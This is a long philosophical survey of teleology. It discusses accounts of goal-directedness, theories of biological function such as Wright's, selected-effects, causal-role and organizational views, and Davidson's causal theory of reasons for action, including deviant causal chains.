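Other philosophers require a negative feedback mechanism, which includes something that senses the error. This also excludes the marble, which has no sensor, but it means that goals are no longer defined by behaviour alone. Kodaj thinks neither addition is necessary because the marble is not persistent. If we glue ridges to the inside of the bowl to make a maze, the marble gets stuck, whereas a rat would go round them or climb over. The Sun does not persistently aim to attract the Earth either, because nothing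 can block gravity and so its pull never has an obstacle to overcome.

The reply about the Sun is convincing, but the one about the marble is less so. A marble will roll round a narrow peg and carry on to the bottom, so it gets past some obstacles, and the rat differs by getting past many more. Tugby asks why we should not accept that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree. This follows naturally from Nagel's own view that goal-directedness comes in degrees. But then having a goal no longer separates animals from marbles, and we have to look for the difference in how goal-directed each is, or in something else.

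### Which outcome is the goal?

Israel Scheffler raised the problem of multiple goals in 1959. If a rat always touches its food with its snout before eating and always defecates afterwards, then behaviour that is plastic and persistent towards eating is also plastic and persistent towards touching the food and defecating. The analysis seems to count all three as goals, even if one is only a by-product.

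Kodaj replies that touching the food is part of eating it, so including it in the goal is harmless. Defecating is a separate event, which an experimenter could prevent while still letting the rat eat. Some accompaniments cannot be removed, such as the rat's heartbeat or the food's tiny gravitational pull, but Kodaj says we can ignore them because they are present whatever the rat does. He admits that the exact rule is hard to state, but points out that the same difficulty arises for dispositions that nobody finds mysterious. When a wine glass breaks, its fragments always attract one another slightly, but we do not conclude that fragility is partly a disposition to do this.

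Separating the outcomes can have an awkward result. In a thermostat, the temperatures of the room and the metal strip normally rise and fall together. If someone holds a candle under the strip, the strip stays warm, the boiler stays off and the room gets cold. By Kodaj's test, the thermostat's goal is a warm strip, although people install thermostats to keep rooms warm. One could accept this and say that the warm room is our goal rather than the thermostat's, but then the goal the analysis finds in a machine may not be the one we had in mind when we called it goal-directed.

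Plastic behaviour reaches the same end from different beginnings. Andrew Woodfield objected in 1976 that we can make any behaviour look plastic by describing its beginning more finely than its end. Suppose a defective rat finds food from only one starting position. If we count two starting positions as different whenever they differ by a single molecule, the rat succeeds from an enormous number of them. Kodaj answers that we must describe the start and the end at the same level of detail, which seems right. If we also distinguish final states by single molecules, the many beginnings lead to many ends, so the behaviour no longer looks plastic.

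### When the goal is missing

Unreached goals are a harder problem. Whatever gives the rabbit its goal must hold even if the fox catches it, and patterns of successful behaviour do not provide this. Tugby gives the example of a baby who cries at night while his parents are asleep. He may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, but he got none of them, so the outcome does not determine which he wanted. If goals consist in patterns of behaviour, there may be no fact about what the baby's goal was, rather than a fact we don't know.

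Some goals are impossible to reach. Scientists may search for a chemical element that does not exist, and then there is no route to it for their behaviour to follow. Such cases are an even greater problem for feedback accounts in which corrections depend on signals from the goal, because a nonexistent element cannot send signals. In 1950, Rosenblueth and Wiener rejected the view that a designer's intention supplies the goal when a machine fails, because a weapon might persistently home in on targets that its designer never intended.

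A better reply refers to what the system would do in other circumstances. Scheffler imagined a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at a door that never opens. If the door had opened, the dog would have gone out. Kodaj uses this idea to define having a goal as having a plastic and persistent *disposition* to reach it. Just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking, a rat can be disposed to reach food even if every passage is blocked.

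Lowell Nissen pointed out in 1997 that what the dog would do may not match its goal. If it is freezing outside, a dog that has been pawing at the door to get out might feel the cold when the door opens and decide to stay. We could say that the dog would leave if its goal did not change, but this uses goals to define a goal. We could say instead that it would leave under ideal conditions, but Tugby doubts that we can tell which conditions are ideal without already knowing what the dog is trying to do.

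Tugby also asks what makes it true that the dog would leave. If the answer is that it has the goal of leaving, the explanation is circular. This worry is less serious for simple machines. A thermostat whose boiler has run out of fuel never warms the room, but its strip, switch and wiring, which can be described without mentioning goals, make it true that it would do so if someone supplied fuel. The dog's nervous system may likewise make it true that the dog would leave, but it would also make the dog stay in if the weather were cold enough. The reductionist still needs a way to tell which of the many conditionals true of the dog reveal its goal.

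Conditionals don't help with the scientists' imaginary element, because there are no circumstances in which our world contains it and they find it. Frederick Adams proposed in 1979 that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. A representation can exist when the thing it represents does not, so his proposal would cover both unreached and impossible goals. But it still needs an account of what makes something a representation. The dial plainly represents a temperature to us, but it is much less clear that it represents one to the thermostat. If the best account of representation relies on goals or functions, the reduction is incomplete.

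Tugby turns to irreducible powers because of these difficulties. Kodaj defends the definition by plasticity and persistence, but adds irreducibility to define the stronger kind of teleology that physicalists reject. The reductive account works best for systems whose mechanisms we understand and that could have reached their goals.

### Guidance from a surrounding field

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cybernetic accounts of biological teleology have fallen out of favour, but newer work still defends the importance of plasticity and persistence. In 2012 the biologist Daniel McShea published a theory of how things achieve both, which he has since developed with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock under the name field theory. In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) treat plasticity and persistence as typical signs of goal-directedness rather than a definition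 of it, and look for a physical arrangement that goal-directed systems share.

Babcock and McShea's example is again a homing torpedo. Its electronics are essential but contain no information about where the ship is. That information is in the sound that spreads from the ship through the water. Wherever a current pushes the torpedo, the sound can redirect it as long as it stays within range. Babcock and McShea call the region of sound a *field*, their term for any larger physical structure that contains a thing and acts on it. They argue that direction always comes from a field outside the thing it guides, while the mechanisms inside only respond.

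*Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) supports this with experiments on dung beetles. A beetle rolls its ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line, before other beetles can steal it. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the night sky, the beetles lost their way, while those that could see the Milky Way kept straight. Someone who examined only the beetle's nerves and muscles would miss what was guiding it.

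Caribou in the Arctic move away from mosquitoes, which can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one animal. The mosquito population surrounds the herd and is denser in some places than others, so Babcock and McShea count it as a field that drives the herd towards the places with fewest insects. In an embryo, chemicals from many cells form gradients that guide each cell's development. These fields are inside the embryo but outside the cells they guide.

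The torpedo and the beetle show why looking for the whole explanation inside the system is a mistake, but it is less clear that the field supplies the goal. Babcock and McShea imagine an organism that moves towards light when young and away from it later, because a gene has switched. They count two goal-directed systems, since some field inside the organism probably controls the gene. Yet the light is the same before and after the switch, while the goal is reversed. The organism uses the light to orient itself, but its own state determines whether it approaches or retreats.

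Field theory is compatible with determinism, though it does not require it. Babcock and McShea write that fields guide things "in a predictable but non-deterministic manner", but this does not require gaps in the laws of nature. A field does not fix the path of the thing inside it, because other causes also act on that thing, as an ocean current does on a torpedo. The field, the current and the torpedo's machinery could together determine every movement. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, say that all the causes involved are physical.

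They extend the theory to human intentions. Following David Hume, they hold that reasoning can't move anyone to act without a want or some other feeling. They propose that a want is a field in the brain, larger and longer-lasting than the processes of thought and movement that it physically surrounds. Someone who wants to buy bread may lose her keys and then spend twenty minutes on the phone, but the want persists and she keeps returning to the errand. Larger fields, such as the smell of a bakery or an advertisement, guide the want in turn.

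McShea and Babcock call this speculative and acknowledge that they have no positive evidence from neurobiology. The idea also faces a philosophical difficulty. A torpedo's sound field points to a ship because the sound comes from that ship, but a person can want bread in a town that has none. Even if neuroscientists found a field of the right size in the brain, we would still need to know what made it a want for bread.

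### Can field theory single out living things?

McShea and Babcock accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, with the Earth's gravity as its field. They consider it only minimally so because it has no relevant levels of organisation within it, while a beetle has fields within fields that regulate its growth, movement and internal chemistry. They regard this continuity as an advantage, since life developed from non-living matter and biologists could study how simple goal-directedness became more complex.

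García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that the theory counts too many physical processes as teleological and does not distinguish "terminal" processes from "targeted" ones. Terminal processes follow the tendency of entropy, or disorder, to increase, as when a cup of coffee cools to room temperature. Targeted processes use that tendency to keep a system away from equilibrium, as when an animal takes in food and gives off heat, maintaining an order that would otherwise decay. García-Valdecasas argues that living systems generate their own sources of guidance and are directed at themselves as well as at things outside them.

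In a related criticism of the whole cybernetic tradition, Nahas (2025) argues in *Organisms as Agents* that a goal has to belong to an agent. A thermostat is largely unaffected by whether the room is warm or cold, but a rabbit that stops regulating its temperature dies. This difference gives us a reason to say that the rabbit's temperature matters to the rabbit, and neither Nagel's analysis nor field theory reflects it.

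Babcock and McShea respond to the general charge that their concept of a field is too permissive by arguing that it is no broader than the concept of a mechanism, which scientists find useful. This defends the concept but does not answer García-Valdecasas's question about what distinguishes living systems from other things that fields guide. Their example of a hurricane is more relevant to that question because it shows that self-maintenance is not unique to life. A hurricane draws energy from warm, moist air and forms an eye and a surrounding wall of cloud that help to keep it going. García-Valdecasas can answer that a hurricane does not generate its own guidance in the way that an organism does. Babcock and McShea agree that an embryo's cells produce the gradients that guide them, but they hold that the form of these gradients comes from outside the embryo, through natural selection acting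 on its ancestors.

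## Explaining things by their consequences, since the 1960s

Feedback accounts define goal-directedness by what a system does or by the mechanism inside it. In the 1960s and 1970s several philosophers proposed instead that something has a goal or a function if its consequences help to explain why it is there. The first was the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Taylor who criticised the 1943 paper on feedback). In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), he attacked behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained what animals and people do by links between stimuli and responses. He proposed that behaviour is teleological when it occurs because it is required for a goal.

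### What the goal requires

Suppose a fox approaches a rabbit from the east and the only burrow lies to the west. The rabbit must run west to survive, and on Taylor's proposal that is why it runs west. If the burrow lay to the north, survival would require running north, and the rabbit would run north. The explanation cites a fact about how rabbit, fox and burrow are arranged now, which an observer could establish before the rabbit moves. It does not cite the rabbit's later survival as a cause. The corresponding law would be that whenever a system and its surroundings are such that goal G requires behaviour B, B occurs.

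A behaviourist could accept this as a rough generalisation about rabbits, but would expect it to follow from more basic laws that do not mention goals. Taylor thought only evidence could settle the matter. On each occasion we can describe the light reaching the rabbit's eyes and the state of its brain without mentioning survival, but these descriptions may not fall under a general law of their own. Perhaps the situations in which rabbits run west have nothing in common except that survival requires running west. The law about what survival requires would then be basic. We would not need to explain further why a rabbit did what it needed to, but if it stood still when it needed to run, we would have to find some interference, such as an injury, to explain that.

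Taylor was right that nobody can rule out basic teleological laws by definition. However, a torpedo also turns left when hitting the ship requires a left turn, and that regularity follows entirely from its circuits. The success of a teleological generalisation is therefore not much evidence that it is basic, and biologists have often found mechanisms behind those that are true of animals.

The word "required" is also too strong. If two burrows are equally close, the rabbit runs to one of them in order to survive, even though it could have run to the other instead. The American philosopher Larry Wright replaced the requirement with a tendency. As Koons states the formula in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* (1998), behaviour B occurs for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G and occurs because it tends to bring about G.

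### Wright's analysis of functions

Wright published a matching analysis of functions in 1973. It says that the function of X is Z if

(a) X is there because it does Z, and
(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Wright included the second clause to deal with cases like oxygen in the blood. Oxygen is there because it combines readily with haemoglobin, but its function is to release energy in the tissues. Combining with haemoglobin is how the oxygen gets into the blood, not a consequence of its being there.

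Wright's analysis covers artefacts as well as organs. A chair is there because someone made it knowing that chairs support people who sit on them. The analysis also separates functions from lucky uses, since noses hold up spectacles but that is not why they are there. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright's article with reorienting the whole debate and describes much of the later literature as refining its idea.

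The claim that a heart exists "because it pumps blood" can refer to the general tendency of hearts to pump blood in animals built in a certain way, rather than to any future heartbeat. Hearts had this tendency long before any particular heart formed, and it helped bring that heart about by enabling the animal's ancestors to survive and breed. This answers the objection Spinoza would raise, that a heart has to exist before it can pump, so its pumping cannot explain why it exists. A heart that stops on the day of birth has the same explanation as one that beats for eighty years, so Wright's analysis allows for ends that a thing never achieves, as any theory of final causes must.

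Christopher Boorse attacked Wright's analysis in 1976 with the case of a leaking hose. A scientist connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. He notices a break in the hose, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise he would have repaired it, and the release of gas is a consequence of the break. Wright's analysis therefore implies that the function of the break is to release chlorine, which is absurd.

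If Wright denied that the break has a function because the gas explains only why it persists, not why it first appeared, he would also have to deny functions to traits that arose by chance mutation and are maintained by natural selection. Koons adds examples that do not involve people. Ice in a crack in a rock may hold the crack open, which allows the ice to stay there. Fast water can keep a channel free of silt, which keeps the water fast. Both satisfy Wright's two clauses, although ice and rivers do not seem to have functions. Wright's formula describes a causal loop found in many things besides organs, so it needs a further condition.

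### Natural selection as the missing condition

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander specified the kind of history that makes "because it does Z" true. On their *selected-effects* theories, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Some ancestral animals, for example, had hearts that circulated blood a little better than others' did. These animals left more offspring because of the better circulation, and the offspring inherited similar hearts. After many generations most of the population had them. A heart beating today exists partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is its function.

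A small reproductive advantage is enough to spread a trait through a population. Suppose that 1 animal in 100 has the better heart, that such animals leave 5 per cent more offspring than the others, and that offspring always resemble their parents. The ratio of better hearts to ordinary ones starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 5 per cent each generation. Half the population has the better heart after about 94 generations, and 99 animals in 100 have it after about 190.

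The heart's thumping sound spreads just as fast. Excluding it requires the claim that natural selection favoured hearts *for* pumping and not for thumping, meaning that silent hearts would have spread if they had pumped equally well, while noisy ones that did not pump would have disappeared. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, distinguishes a strong version of the theory, in which the trait's effect must have given its owners an advantage over rivals, from a weak version that does not require such selection, only that the effect helped ancestors to reproduce and so helped to produce the trait in their descendants. Philosophers call all these theories *etiological* because they define a thing's function by its causal history.

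Boorse's hose has no ancestors, so the theory excludes it, along with the ice and the river. The theory also explains malfunction. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has pumping as its function, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did. Millikan calls such functions "proper functions", and her *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) stresses that a device can have one it cannot perform.

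Paul Davies objected in 2001 that the theory cannot have this advantage. He argued that if something is a heart because it belongs to a type that natural selection favoured for pumping, then an object that cannot pump does not belong to the type and so is not a heart, even a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply by Ema Sullivan-Bissett, who adds a condition on structure. We can recognise a heart by its chambers, valves and position, and then consult its ancestry to learn what it is supposed to do. This seems to answer Davies, at least where disease leaves enough of the structure in place.

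### Harvey's heart and other difficulties

William Harvey identified the function of the heart in the early seventeenth century, more than two hundred years before Darwin published his theory. He evidently did not mean that natural selection had favoured hearts for pumping. Millikan replies that she is giving a theoretical definition of what functions are, not analysing what people mean by "function". People could likewise identify water before anyone knew its chemical composition. Neander, by contrast, analyses the concept of function that present-day biologists use, which need not be Harvey's.

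Millikan's reply is better than Neander's. Koons argues against Neander that if biologists meant "selected for" by "function", a critic of Darwinism would have to deny that eyes have functions before he could state his case. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, say that on a selected-effects theory Harvey was merely lucky that what he saw hearts doing was also what natural selection had favoured. But this was hardly luck, because organs tend to keep doing what natural selection favoured them for. Studying what an organ does now is therefore a good way to find out its function, even for someone with the wrong theory of where organs come from.

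New traits are harder to accommodate. The first animal with a useful mutation has no ancestors that benefited from it, so on this theory the new trait has no function. Koons argues that the theory becomes incoherent when applied to sperm and eggs, since neither could do its job before the other existed, and the first ones had no predecessors to give them a function. "Incoherent" is too strong, because the first sperm could have fertilised eggs before doing so became their function. But it is still odd to say that the first sperm had no function when they did exactly what later sperm do.

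Nguyen makes the drawback clearer in *A Functional Naturalism* by imagining the first living cell that biologists assemble from lifeless molecules. It has a container, a store of information that controls its growth and reproduction, and a part that draws energy from its surroundings. Without this last part the cell would die, so Nguyen concludes that the part's function is to provide energy, even though the cell has no ancestors. To argue that this function does not come from the biologists' intentions, Nguyen adds an expert who, after a blow to the head, confuses the energy-supplying part with the information store but still assembles a perfect copy of the cell. She intends the part to store information, yet it still seems to be for providing energy.

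A defender of selected effects can say that the part keeps the cell alive without being *for* keeping it alive. Some defenders say the same about an exact copy of an animal that forms by accident. The position is consistent but awkward in laboratory practice. If the energy supply failed, a biologist would naturally say that something in the cell had gone wrong, but under the theory this would not be true until the cell had descendants.

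Old traits raise the opposite problem. Some cave fish live in darkness but still have eyes, which natural selection once favoured for seeing. Godfrey-Smith deals with this by counting only recent selection, so an organ loses its function once natural selection stops maintaining it for that effect. Critics reply that no precise date separates recent from ancient selection, but functions might fade gradually, as the organs do. Tugby mentions sea turtles, which use their flippers to dig holes for their eggs. Digging seems to be a function of the flippers whether or not natural selection first favoured them for it. Counting recent selection may cover this case too, if turtles whose flippers dig badly have been leaving fewer hatchlings.

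### Does the theory put functions in the wrong place?

García-Valdecasas and Deacon make a more general objection, describing natural selection as a passive filter that lets some organisms' traits through to the next generation and blocks others but does not build or run anything. Organisms do all the physical work of staying alive and producing offspring. A heart has to circulate blood before natural selection can favour it for doing so. On their view, a function is the work that leads to survival and reproduction, so it should come before selection as a cause, whereas the selected-effects theory makes it a result of selection.

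They add that the theory leads to a vicious regress. Today's hearts get their function from the success of earlier hearts, which got theirs from hearts earlier still, and so on without end. This part of the objection fails because the earliest hearts, or the pulsing vessels that preceded them, could move fluid without having that as their function. Their descendants acquired the function because the pumping helped, so the regress ends with those first hearts or vessels.

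The heart's pumping keeps an animal alive, but the historical fact that makes pumping its function adds nothing to the animal's blood pressure. An accidental copy of the heart with no history would pump just as well. Defenders of this answer can accept this and say that the heart's function explains why there are hearts rather than how they work. Anyone who wants a trait's function to help keep its owner alive now needs a different account.

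García-Valdecasas and Deacon propose that we can identify a part's function by the direction and amount of its contribution, at each moment, to the work an organism does against decay. Physicists similarly assign a speed to a projectile at an instant. For example, we could compare the rate at which a mammal's metabolism produces heat with the rate at which its skin loses it. An advantage of this approach is that functions can be measured and exist in the present. But a heart that has stopped contributes nothing, so García-Valdecasas and Deacon have to explain how pumping can still be its function. They acknowledge that their theory needs further work to meet objections like those raised against Robert Cummins.

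### What a part contributes

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Cummins rejected Wright's question. He complained that earlier philosophers had assumed without argument that we name a part's function to explain why the part is there. He thought we name it to explain what the larger system can do. To explain how an animal delivers oxygen to its tissues, a physiologist breaks this capacity down into simpler ones. The lungs load the blood with oxygen, the heart pushes it round and the vessels direct it. Relative to this analysis, the heart's function is to pump. The physiologist can then break down the heart's capacity to pump into what its chambers and valves do.

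This *causal-role* theory does not depend on a trait's history, so it applies as easily to a new mutation or an artificial cell as to a heart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ron Amundson and George Lauder argued in 1994 that palaeontologists have to use causal-role functions, because they seldom know what natural selection favoured in extinct animals but can work out from a fossil jaw how the animal would have bitten.

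Cummins's theory attributes functions too widely. Mist helps to produce rainbows, rocks in a river may help to widen its delta, and certain genes contribute to a body's capacity to develop cancer. The theory counts all of these contributions as functions. Cummins held that an analysis is more worthwhile when it explains a sophisticated capacity by the complicated organisation of much simpler ones. This gives a reason to discount the rocks, but a cancer is complex enough to justify an analysis. The theory also cannot account for malfunction. It implies that a heart that cannot circulate enough blood because of a hole in its inner wall lacks the function of doing so, and therefore has not malfunctioned.

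Tugby would repair the theory by counting only contributions to a system's goals, which brings back the question of what a goal is. Many philosophers instead accept both kinds of function. Justin Garson, whose view Tugby describes, distinguishes the question of why a trait is there, which selected effects answer, from the question of what it does, which causal roles answer. Cummins would not have accepted this division, because he denied that functions explain the presence of parts at all. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* argues against him that functions can explain why parts are present. If hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped, then the same effect explains both how those animals worked and why there are still hearts. But only the question of why a trait is there concerns what it is *for* in a sense that could interest Aristotle, because a causal role by itself is not teleological.

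### Parts that maintain the system that maintains them

Organizational accounts try to define functions by how a system works now, without implying that mist has the function of making rainbows. In an influential version that Matteo Mossio, Cristián Saborido and Alvaro Moreno gave in 2009, a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organised system that in turn maintains the part. The heart circulates blood, which carries oxygen to the whole body, including the heart's own cells. A rainbow does not help to maintain the mist that produces it. A candle flame does maintain itself, but the theory also requires different parts to make different contributions, and the flame has too little of this division of labour to qualify.

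Cooper (2017), in *Two directions for teleology*, explains that these theorists regard an organism as closed, because its parts and processes form a circle in which each depends on others for its continued existence, but also as open, because energy and matter constantly flow through it. Cooper takes the theory to conflict with the idea that all causation is ultimately the efficient causation of physics. The circle alone does not establish this conflict, because each step in it can be an ordinary physical process. For example, the heart's beat at noon sustains the body that sustains the heart at one o'clock.

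Reproduction is a difficulty for the theory. A father's sperm do not keep him alive, and a mother's milk feeds someone else, but both plainly have functions. Organizational theorists respond by treating parent and child as parts of one system that extends over generations. The organs that produce sperm help to maintain this system, which later contains new organs of the same kind.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2016 that this response turns the theory into the one it was meant to replace. Under this response, the son's organs have their function because earlier organs of the same kind in that line did the same thing and so led to their existence. Selected-effects theories began by applying Wright's formula to ancestors in this way.

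The argument works for sperm and milk, and a similar one applies within a single life. Your heart still exists this evening because it pumped this morning, so it too exists because of what it does. Organizational accounts don't require competition with rivals, however, so they are closer to Buller's weak version than to theories of natural selection in the strict sense. They also retain one advantage, since they imply that a self-maintaining cell made in a laboratory could acquire functions within minutes instead of generations. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* (2023) notes that they do not fit easily into the usual division between theories about how systems work and theories about why their parts exist.

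### Selected crystals

Mark Bedau argued in 1991 that natural selection is not enough for teleology either. In his example, which Nguyen describes, a population of crystals evolves in a world without life. Crystals can evolve if they grow in layers that copy flaws in the layers below, then break into fragments that start new crystals. A flaw that makes crystals break more readily will spread. The flaw is there because it has this effect, and it has the right history of variation, inheritance and selection, but Bedau thinks nothing in this world happens for the sake of anything.

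Bedau argues that nothing can be good or bad for a crystal. If the flaw disappeared, there would be fewer crystals, but no crystal would be worse off. A heart, by contrast, benefits its owner. He concludes that teleology involves value, and Koons sets out the three ways Bedau thinks it might do so. In the first, a trait has a good effect. In the second, the trait is there because of an effect that also happens to be good. In the third, the trait is there partly *because* the effect is good. Bedau thought that biology uses only the first two.

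This is unwelcome to *value-free* naturalists, who hold that the facts science describes include no values. They might reply that a trait has a function only if natural selection favoured it for some effect and it is part of a living thing. This would exclude the crystals, which are not alive. Bedau can fairly ask why being alive should matter. His own answer is that living things can flourish or suffer harm, but value-free naturalists cannot use it. Bedau himself later defended a theory of life on which, as Nguyen points out, crystals like these would be alive.

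The other option is to accept that the crystals' flaws have functions. John Basl and Ronald Sandler wrote in 2013 that a history of selection is sufficient for genuine teleology. If the crystals evolved until they had parts that repaired damage and resisted rivals, it would be increasingly hard to deny that those parts were for something, yet they would have arisen through selection, which Bedau thinks is insufficient for teleology. His example is persuasive mainly because its crystals are so simple. Functions also don't always benefit their owner. A honeybee that stings to defend the hive usually dies, although this is what its sting is for. The sting can be called good for the colony, but "good for" then means little more than "helps to perpetuate", and the flaw is good for the crystals in that sense too.

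### A causal fact as a cause

Koons thinks that philosophers gave up on Wright's formula too soon. On his reading, the formula describes *higher-order causation*, in which a causal fact is itself a cause. Wings cause flight, and this is causation of the ordinary kind. If the fact that wings cause flight then helps to bring it about that there are wings, that is higher-order causation. Let W stand for having wings, F for flying, and B for being a bird of a certain species in its usual surroundings. Slightly simplified, Koons's condition for flight to be what wings are for is

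(W and B → F) ⇝ W

where → marks a causal law and ⇝ means "is causally relevant to". The law on the left helps to explain the wings on the right.

Millikan had denied that this makes sense unless it is shorthand for a claim about the past. She asked how the truth that X now does Z could cause anything else to be true now. Koons replies that the tendency of wings to produce flight is a general fact about how the world works, not a fact about the present case. It holds at all times, so it could have influenced past events.

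It is harder to say what it means for such a fact to influence anything. By one common test, a cause makes its effect more likely. To apply it, we would compare the chance of there being wings if wings promote flight with the chance if they do not. But given the actual state of the world, there is no chance that wings fail to promote flight, so there is no second figure to compare. Koons therefore uses *situation theory*, developed by the logician Jon Barwise, which deals with parts of the world that contain some facts and leave out others. One such situation, in which some winged ancestors escaped their predators and bred, includes their wings, the air, the predators and the fact that wings produce flight. Without that last fact, the rest is not enough to bring about the birds' survival or the wings of their descendants, so the causal fact was an indispensable part of the cause.

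To exclude the ice in the crack, Koons adds two conditions. The functions that satisfy Wright's formula in a given kind of thing must form a mostly harmonious system, and this harmony must help to explain why things of that kind exist. A function is in harmony with others if performing it makes many of them more likely to succeed and does not seriously hinder most of them. For example, flying helps a bird to feed, and feeding gives it the energy to fly. The ice has only one effect that satisfies the formula, so it has no other function for that effect to harmonise with. Koons defines a thing's good as the successful exercise of its main functions, so he can agree with Bedau that functions and value are connected without treating value as something extra in nature.

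The definition also handles exceptions surprisingly well. A severely injured body may lower its metabolic rate, but only when many other functions have already failed. Koons counts this as harmonious because it makes recovery more likely given those failures. He says that the wings of an accidental duplicate of a bird are for flying if something with its internal organisation would more likely than not have arisen through the usual kind of history. A stone accidentally chipped into the shape of a crude arrowhead does not qualify, because such stones can easily form by accident.

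On this view, natural selection explains how functions arise but does not define what a function is. Koons thinks that if animals had come into existence as the book of Genesis describes, their eyes would still have been for seeing. He also wants to allow that abilities that never helped anyone reproduce, such as enjoying beauty for its own sake, can have functions, although his definition would still require that their effects help explain why we have them.

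Millikan's supporters can accept the deletion test and still doubt that it reveals a new kind of cause. By Koons's own reasoning, the law that fire produces smoke is causally relevant whenever a fire produces smoke, so causal facts play a role in every ordinary case of causation. The wings are distinctive because their chain of causes leads back to more wings, and a list of ancestors, flights and offspring can describe that loop. Someone who thinks that laws only summarise particular events will prefer the list. Koons's version has more to offer someone who thinks that laws help to make things happen. On that view, the tendency of wings to produce flight is part of what produced the wings, so an explanation by consequences can be literally causal without any cause coming after its effect.

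## Reasons and goals in the explanation of action, since the 1960s

It is hard to doubt that people act for ends, even for philosophers who doubt that wings are really for anything. Someone who boards a train to get to London can say what her goal is, weigh it against others, and get off if she learns that the train is going to Leeds, so her behaviour has a goal if any behaviour does. It is less clear how the goal explains the behaviour, and whether "she boarded it in order to get to London" gives a cause.

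When the American philosopher Donald Davidson considered in 1963 whether explaining an action by a reason means citing a cause, the prevailing view was that it does not. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of his contemporaries held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling. Influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, they thought that a reason explains an action by showing what the action is. If we learn that a driver raised his arm to signal a turn, we see the movement as a signal. Davidson did more than anyone else to overturn this consensus, and the causal view has been dominant since.

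### Two reasons for one action

Suppose a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler outside. Davidson held that the man does only one thing, which we can describe in four ways. His wanting to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it gives him no reason for alerting the prowler. A reason therefore explains an action only under some descriptions. Davidson took a reason to have two parts, a belief and what he called a "pro attitude", which can be a desire, a value, a sense of duty or a passing whim. The agent favours actions of a certain kind and believes that this action, under the relevant description, is of that kind.

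But someone can have such a reason, and do what it recommends, without acting on it. Davidson imagines someone who poisons a man called Charles. The poisoner wants to spare Charles pain and also wants him out of the way. Both desires favour the poisoning, and the poisoner may sincerely believe that he acted from mercy when he really acted from the other motive. Since he had both reasons, and both made the poisoning look worthwhile to him, something else must determine which of them he acted on. Davidson's answer is that only one of them caused the action. As a first approximation, a person does A for reason R if

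"Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (Davidson 1963) argues that an agent's primary reason for an action consists of a pro attitude towards actions with some property, together with a belief that the action has that property, and that this reason causes the action.

The example shows that a reason can fit an action well without explaining it. It does not prove that the missing element is causation, which Davidson proposed partly as a challenge to others to find a better answer.

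One objection was that causes require laws, and there is no law that people who want light flip switches. Davidson agreed that there is no strict law of this kind, but argued that a causal claim implies only that some law covers the two events under some description. Suppose that a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. Similarly, the law that connects a desire with an action may describe both in physical or chemical terms. This answers the objection, although critics later asked whether, on this account, the fact that something is a desire makes any difference to what it causes.

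### From a future goal to a present desire

Davidson's theory removes the puzzle about how a future event can explain a present one. In another of his examples, a man boards a plane marked "London" to get to England, but the plane is going to London, Ontario. The theory can explain his action even though he never reaches England, because he already had the desire to be there and the belief about the plane when he boarded.

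Spinoza had said much the same about the man who builds a house. Davidson's version is more exact because it includes the belief that connects the means to the end and requires that belief and desire together cause the action. The goal then appears in the explanation only as the object of the desire. If desires and beliefs are natural states of a person, nothing more is needed to fit human purposes into nature. The remaining task is to explain, without appealing to purpose, what makes a brain state a desire for England rather than for Ontario.

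This would naturalize only the purposes of creatures that have desires, so it would not naturalize the acorn's. Even for human beings, it works only if we can say which effects of desires are actions.

### The climber's grip

In 1973 Davidson himself published the best-known counterexample to the simple causal theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His desire and belief favour loosening his hold and cause him to loosen it, but he does not do so intentionally. Philosophers call such a causal chain *deviant*. Replacing the desire with an intention does not help, because the climber might decide to let go and then lose control of his hands before he acts on the decision.

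A causal chain can also become deviant after the agent has acted. In a case that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his intended victim and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The climber's case is more serious for a theory of what action is, because the climber does nothing intentionally, while this man at least fires the gun intentionally.

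David Armstrong proposed that events must follow, at least roughly, the course that the agent worked out in advance. The gunman planned for the bullet to reach the victim, and his plan did not include the pigs. Keil objects in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that events always depart a little from our plans, which leave out most of the details anyway. The gunman still kills intentionally if the bullet enters an inch to the left of where he aimed. We therefore need to know which departures matter, and we cannot learn this from the plan. Armstrong's proposal also does not help with the climber, who may have no plan for how his decision will move his fingers.

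Alvin Goldman suggested in 1970 that desires cause actions in some characteristic way, and that philosophers could leave it to neurophysiologists to find out what that way is. Keil replies that there is no distinction in nature between normal and deviant chains. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in being unwanted and do not form a class that a chemist could pick out. The comparison works for the pigs and bullets but is less persuasive for the climber, because a physiologist might well find that trembling and voluntary release involve different pathways. However, the physiologist would have to know which movements were voluntary before sorting the pathways.

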